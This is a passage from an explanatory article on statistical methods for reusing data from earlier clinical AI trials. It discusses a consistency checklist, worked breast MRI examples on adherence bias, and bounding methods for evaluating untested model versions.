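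### The checklist for reusing old data

Old records are useful only if the same patients would have had similar care and outcomes in the new trial. Nercessian and colleagues provide a four-part checklist.

| Part | What should match between trials | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Population consistency | Eligibility, recruitment, patient characteristics, disease frequency and response to treatment | Protocols, recruitment logs, baseline data |
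| Outcome consistency | Definition and measurement of the outcome | Endpoint definitions, follow-up procedures |
| Intervention consistency | The care that a recommendation triggers | Intervention protocols, standardisation documents, data on adherence to the care pathway |
| Implementation consistency | Clinicians' compliance with recommendations, and measurement of the inputs that both versions use | Adherence rates, overrides, time to treatment, measurement protocols |

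Population differences can be subtle. For example, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer, today's participants will have fewer cancers than similar women in the old trial. Evaluators who have recorded tamoxifen use can compare today's participants with those in the old trial separately for women who take the drug and women who don't.

To check intervention consistency, evaluators need to compare what staff were supposed to do. On the surgical ward from the earlier example, the AI version stayed the same when nurses gained the authority to give the first antibiotic dose, but the intervention changed. Evaluators should not pool patients treated just before and just after that change without checking how much it mattered.

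Staff may follow the same protocol more closely in one trial than in the other, so the checklist includes data on pathway adherence as well as the protocols. Standardisation documents help to explain differences. For example, if every nurse was trained in the old trial but only senior nurses are trained in the new one, patients may receive different care even if the written steps are identical.

Implementation consistency covers what clinicians decide and how quickly they act. Adherence rates show how often clinicians followed recommendations, and override patterns show for which patients they did not. Evaluators need both because equal adherence can produce different benefits, as in the earlier example of groups H and L. They also need time to treatment, which adherence rates don't measure.

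The last item under implementation is the models' input data. If the hospital has replaced its scanners, version 1 might flag different women today than it would have during the old trial, so the measured overlap could be wrong.

The checklist rests on a stronger assumption, that clinicians comply with the AI and that patients with the same prediction always receive the same intervention, whichever version made the prediction. Few hospitals achieve this. To estimate the effect under today's conditions, it would be enough for the shared patients to receive the intervention equally often and equally promptly in both trials, and for the same kinds of patients to miss it.

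The checklist includes a comparison of adherence but sets no numerical limits, so evaluators can't use it to decide whether a fall from 95% to 88% should stop them from reusing the data. A significance test can't settle this either, because it can detect a trivial difference in a very large trial and miss a serious one in a small trial. Evaluators need to work out how far a given difference would shift the result.

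### When the old trial delivered more care

The breast MRI example shows how large that shift can be. Suppose an MRI scan lowers a woman's risk by 0.6 percentage points, and being assigned a scan but missing it has no effect. In the old trial, 95% of women assigned to MRI had the scan. Today only 70% do, perhaps because the hospital has fewer appointments.

Among women whom both models flag, the old records show an effect of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 percentage points. Among the new recruits, the effect is 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. With an overlap of 46.6%, BRIDGE gives

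0.466 × 0.57 + 0.534 × 0.42 = 0.49 percentage points.

The true effect of assigning women to MRI today is 0.42 points, so the pooled estimate is about 17% too high. If the hospital had decided in advance to offer MRI only for a benefit of at least 0.45 points, it would wrongly offer it, even if the trial were large enough to make random error negligible.

When the effect of a delivered scan is the same for everyone, the relative error is

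c × (old delivery − today's delivery) / today's delivery.

If the overlap is 46.6% and delivery today is 70%, the gap in delivery must stay below about 15 percentage points to keep the error below 10%. With an overlap of 64.8%, as for the sepsis models, the limit falls to about 11 points because more of the data comes from the old trial. Evaluators can choose a different error limit, but they should do so before seeing the outcomes.

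If delivery has improved since the old trial, the pooled estimate is too low. If delivery was 70% then and is 95% now, the estimate would be 0.50 points when the true value is 0.57, and the hospital might reject a version that is worth using.

If MRI had no effect, the pooled estimate would be zero on average whatever the delivery rates, so unequal delivery would not bias it toward a benefit. But if MRI does have an effect, unequal delivery can mislead readers about how large the benefit is and whether it exceeds a preset minimum.

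Low delivery also makes a trial less likely to detect a benefit. The planned 20,392 patients are enough to detect an effect of 0.6 percentage points. By the same formula, detecting an effect of 0.42 points requires about 45,000.

BRIDGE may recruit no new women whom both versions flag, so it can miss a change in how often these women have MRI. The rate may be different among women whom only version 2 flags, especially if their risk factors are less obvious. Evaluators could solve this by offering MRI to about 320 newly recruited women whom both versions flag, which would be enough to estimate a delivery rate of 70% to within 5 percentage points. They could learn this rate without waiting three years for cancer results.

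Multiplying the old result by 70/95, which turns 0.57 into 0.42, is a valid correction only if the women who now miss the scan would have benefited as much as those who have it. If they would not have benefited at all, the true effect would still be 0.57, and the correction would make the estimate worse.

### Why adjusting for patient characteristics may not help

Evaluators often reweight an old trial so that its patients match today's in age, illness and other recorded characteristics. *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment* (Dahabreh, Robertson and Hernán, 2022) explains why this can fail when some patients do not receive their assigned treatment. The paper discusses applying a trial's results to a wider population, but the same difficulties arise in applying an old trial to today's patients.

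Taking part in a trial can change whether patients receive the treatment. In the MRI example, trial staff might phone women to remind them of appointments. The old result then measures the combined effect of assigning MRI and making the calls. It still applies to a hospital that makes the same calls to similar patients, but not to one that only sends a letter.

A trial may also attract people who are more likely to follow through with treatment for unrecorded reasons, such as greater concern about their health. Dahabreh and colleagues show that researchers then cannot use the trial to determine the effect of assignment in the wider population, even if the hospital copies all the trial's activities. Matching patients by age, for example, does not make them equally likely to attend a scan. The problem is smaller for pragmatic trials, which resemble ordinary care.

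Another option is to estimate the treatment's effect when patients receive it as assigned, and to consider today's delivery separately. An appendix to *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) sketches how to carry such an effect from several trials to a new population. The method uses the usual baseline data, the treatment each patient received, and patient characteristics measured after assignment, so a full event log is useful even when delivery during the trial is high. But Dahabreh and colleagues show that the estimate fails if researchers did not record important factors that influence both treatment and outcome.

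### Setting limits without new patients

Chen and Oberst study what an earlier trial can show about an untested AI version without new patients. Their method applies to trials that randomly assign groups of clinicians to an AI version or to no AI. They assume that a version can affect patients both through its outputs and through its overall performance, which influences how much clinicians trust it.

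They make three main assumptions:

- For the same patient and the same output, a better-performing version never leads to a worse outcome.
- When a version gives no alert, the outcome does not depend on its performance. Clinicians act as they would without any AI, so patients in the control group provide useful data.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

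They also assume that one number, such as accuracy, captures all the differences in performance that matter.

If the new version doesn't alert for a patient, evaluators use the outcomes of similar patients who had no alert in the old trial. If it does, they look for tested versions that also alerted for such patients. Survival under a tested version with worse performance gives a minimum for survival under the new version, and survival under one with better performance gives a maximum. If no tested version alerted for these patients, the range is 0% to 100%.

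Chen and Oberst illustrated this with the simulation mentioned earlier, which has four patient groups of equal size. The simulated trial had a control group without alerts and two AI versions. The ranges below follow from their inputs and do not include the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of patients.

| Who gets an alert | In the trial? | Accuracy | True survival | Range from the old trial |
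|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | 32.5% | 30.0% | Measured directly |
| Second-highest-risk group | Yes | 42.5% | 43.6% | Measured directly |
| Two lowest-risk groups | Yes | 37.5% | 56.9% | Measured directly |
| Everyone except the highest-risk group | No | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4% to 82.5% |
| Two highest-risk groups | No | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1% to 62.5% |

The old trial is enough to show that the best choice here is the version that alerts for everyone except the highest-risk group. Its lowest possible survival is higher than the highest possible survival of the other new version.

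The last range is wide because no tested version sent alerts for the highest-risk group. That group contains a quarter of the patients, so not knowing their survival adds 25 percentage points to the range.

This is a serious limitation for hospital alerts, which usually change mortality by much less. If a lower threshold adds alerts for 3% of patients, and no tested version alerted for them, the range for mortality will be at least 3 percentage points wide. In the earlier example, where two versions disagreed on a tenth of patients, mortality differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The method is more useful when the new version has a higher threshold, because the old trial then includes patients with and without alerts at every score that matters.

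Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several versions that flag different kinds of patients. Including a version that alerts for everyone would not help, because clinicians would soon stop trusting it and its results would then show little about how they respond to a useful alert.

### Testing the assumptions on patients with the same output

A trial of at least two versions also lets evaluators check some of these assumptions. When two tested versions give the same output, any difference in outcomes must come from something other than the output.

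Suppose mortality among patients whom both versions flag is 12% under the more accurate version and 10% under the less accurate one. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the first assumption is false. Among patients whom neither version flags, a real difference in mortality in either direction contradicts the second assumption.

The same comparison can show that patients whom both versions flag do better under the more accurate version. Chen and Oberst's first assumption allows this, but BRIDGE assumes that these patients would have the same outcomes under either version. If the newer version is the more accurate one, the old data would therefore understate its benefit.

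Passing the test does not prove that the assumptions are true, and a small trial can easily pass even when they are false. Detecting the difference between 12% and 10% mortality with 80% probability takes about 3,800 patients per group, counting only those whom both versions flag, and more if the trial randomises whole wards. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% in timely treatment takes only about 300 per group, so a loss of trust would show up in treatment delivery before it showed up in mortality.

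In a later paper from Oberst's group, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) write that the first assumption is likely invalid outside a narrow range of settings. Clinicians who trust a version more will also follow its mistakes more often. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that higher performance improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. They also assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, though this could fail if doctors tend to act against the AI's advice.

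These assumptions narrow the ranges. Zhang and colleagues tested them with simulated decisions based on data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail. On an outcome scale from 0 to 1, their range for a version with a lower alert threshold was 0.33 wide, compared with 0.70 using Chen and Oberst's method. For a retrained model, the widths were 0.12 and 0.36. All their ranges contained the true value, but even a width of 0.12 would be too large to detect most effects of a hospital alert on mortality.

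The newer method works best when evaluators know the correct answer for every patient and the prediction cannot change it. It suits a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, since doctors can review the diagnosis later. It is less suitable for a model that predicts septic shock, because treatment after an alert may prevent the shock.

### How the two methods treat adherence

BRIDGE requires full compliance for reusing the data and calls for checking for differences in adherence. Chen and Oberst require neither compliance nor data on adherence. Under their method, clinicians may follow one version more often than another, provided that its performance explains the difference. Neither method automatically corrects for changes in the hospital since the earlier trial.

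| Why delivery differs | Effect on BRIDGE | Effect on Chen and Oberst's range |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians trust version 2 more because it performs better | The old data understate its benefit | The range allows for this, and old results provide a minimum |
| The hospital has fewer scanners or staff than during the old trial | The old data overstate today's benefit | The range describes the old conditions and may exclude today's result |
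| Version 2 sends more alerts than staff can answer | The old data miss the delays | The range may be wrong if version 2 scores better on the chosen performance measure despite the extra alerts |

The breast MRI figures illustrate the second case. Suppose the old trial had compared clinics using version 1 with clinics using no AI, and version 2 performs better. Under Chen and Oberst's first assumption, the benefit of version 2 for women whom both versions flag is at least 0.57 percentage points. That minimum is correct for the old trial, where 95% of women had the scan, but at a hospital where 70% have it today, the benefit is only 0.42 points.

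Evaluators can combine the two methods. The old trial provides the least information about patients whom only the new version flags, and BRIDGE recruits these patients. Evaluators could first calculate Chen and Oberst's range to see whether the old data are enough to choose between the versions. If not, they could recruit patients whom only the new version flags, plus enough patients whom both versions flag to measure how the intervention is delivered now.

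Either approach depends on what the first trial's researchers stored. Later evaluators need the original inputs to run a new version on, and each tested version's output for every patient. They also need the dated care pathway and a log of decisions, treatments and times, which is more than the reporting guidelines require researchers to publish.
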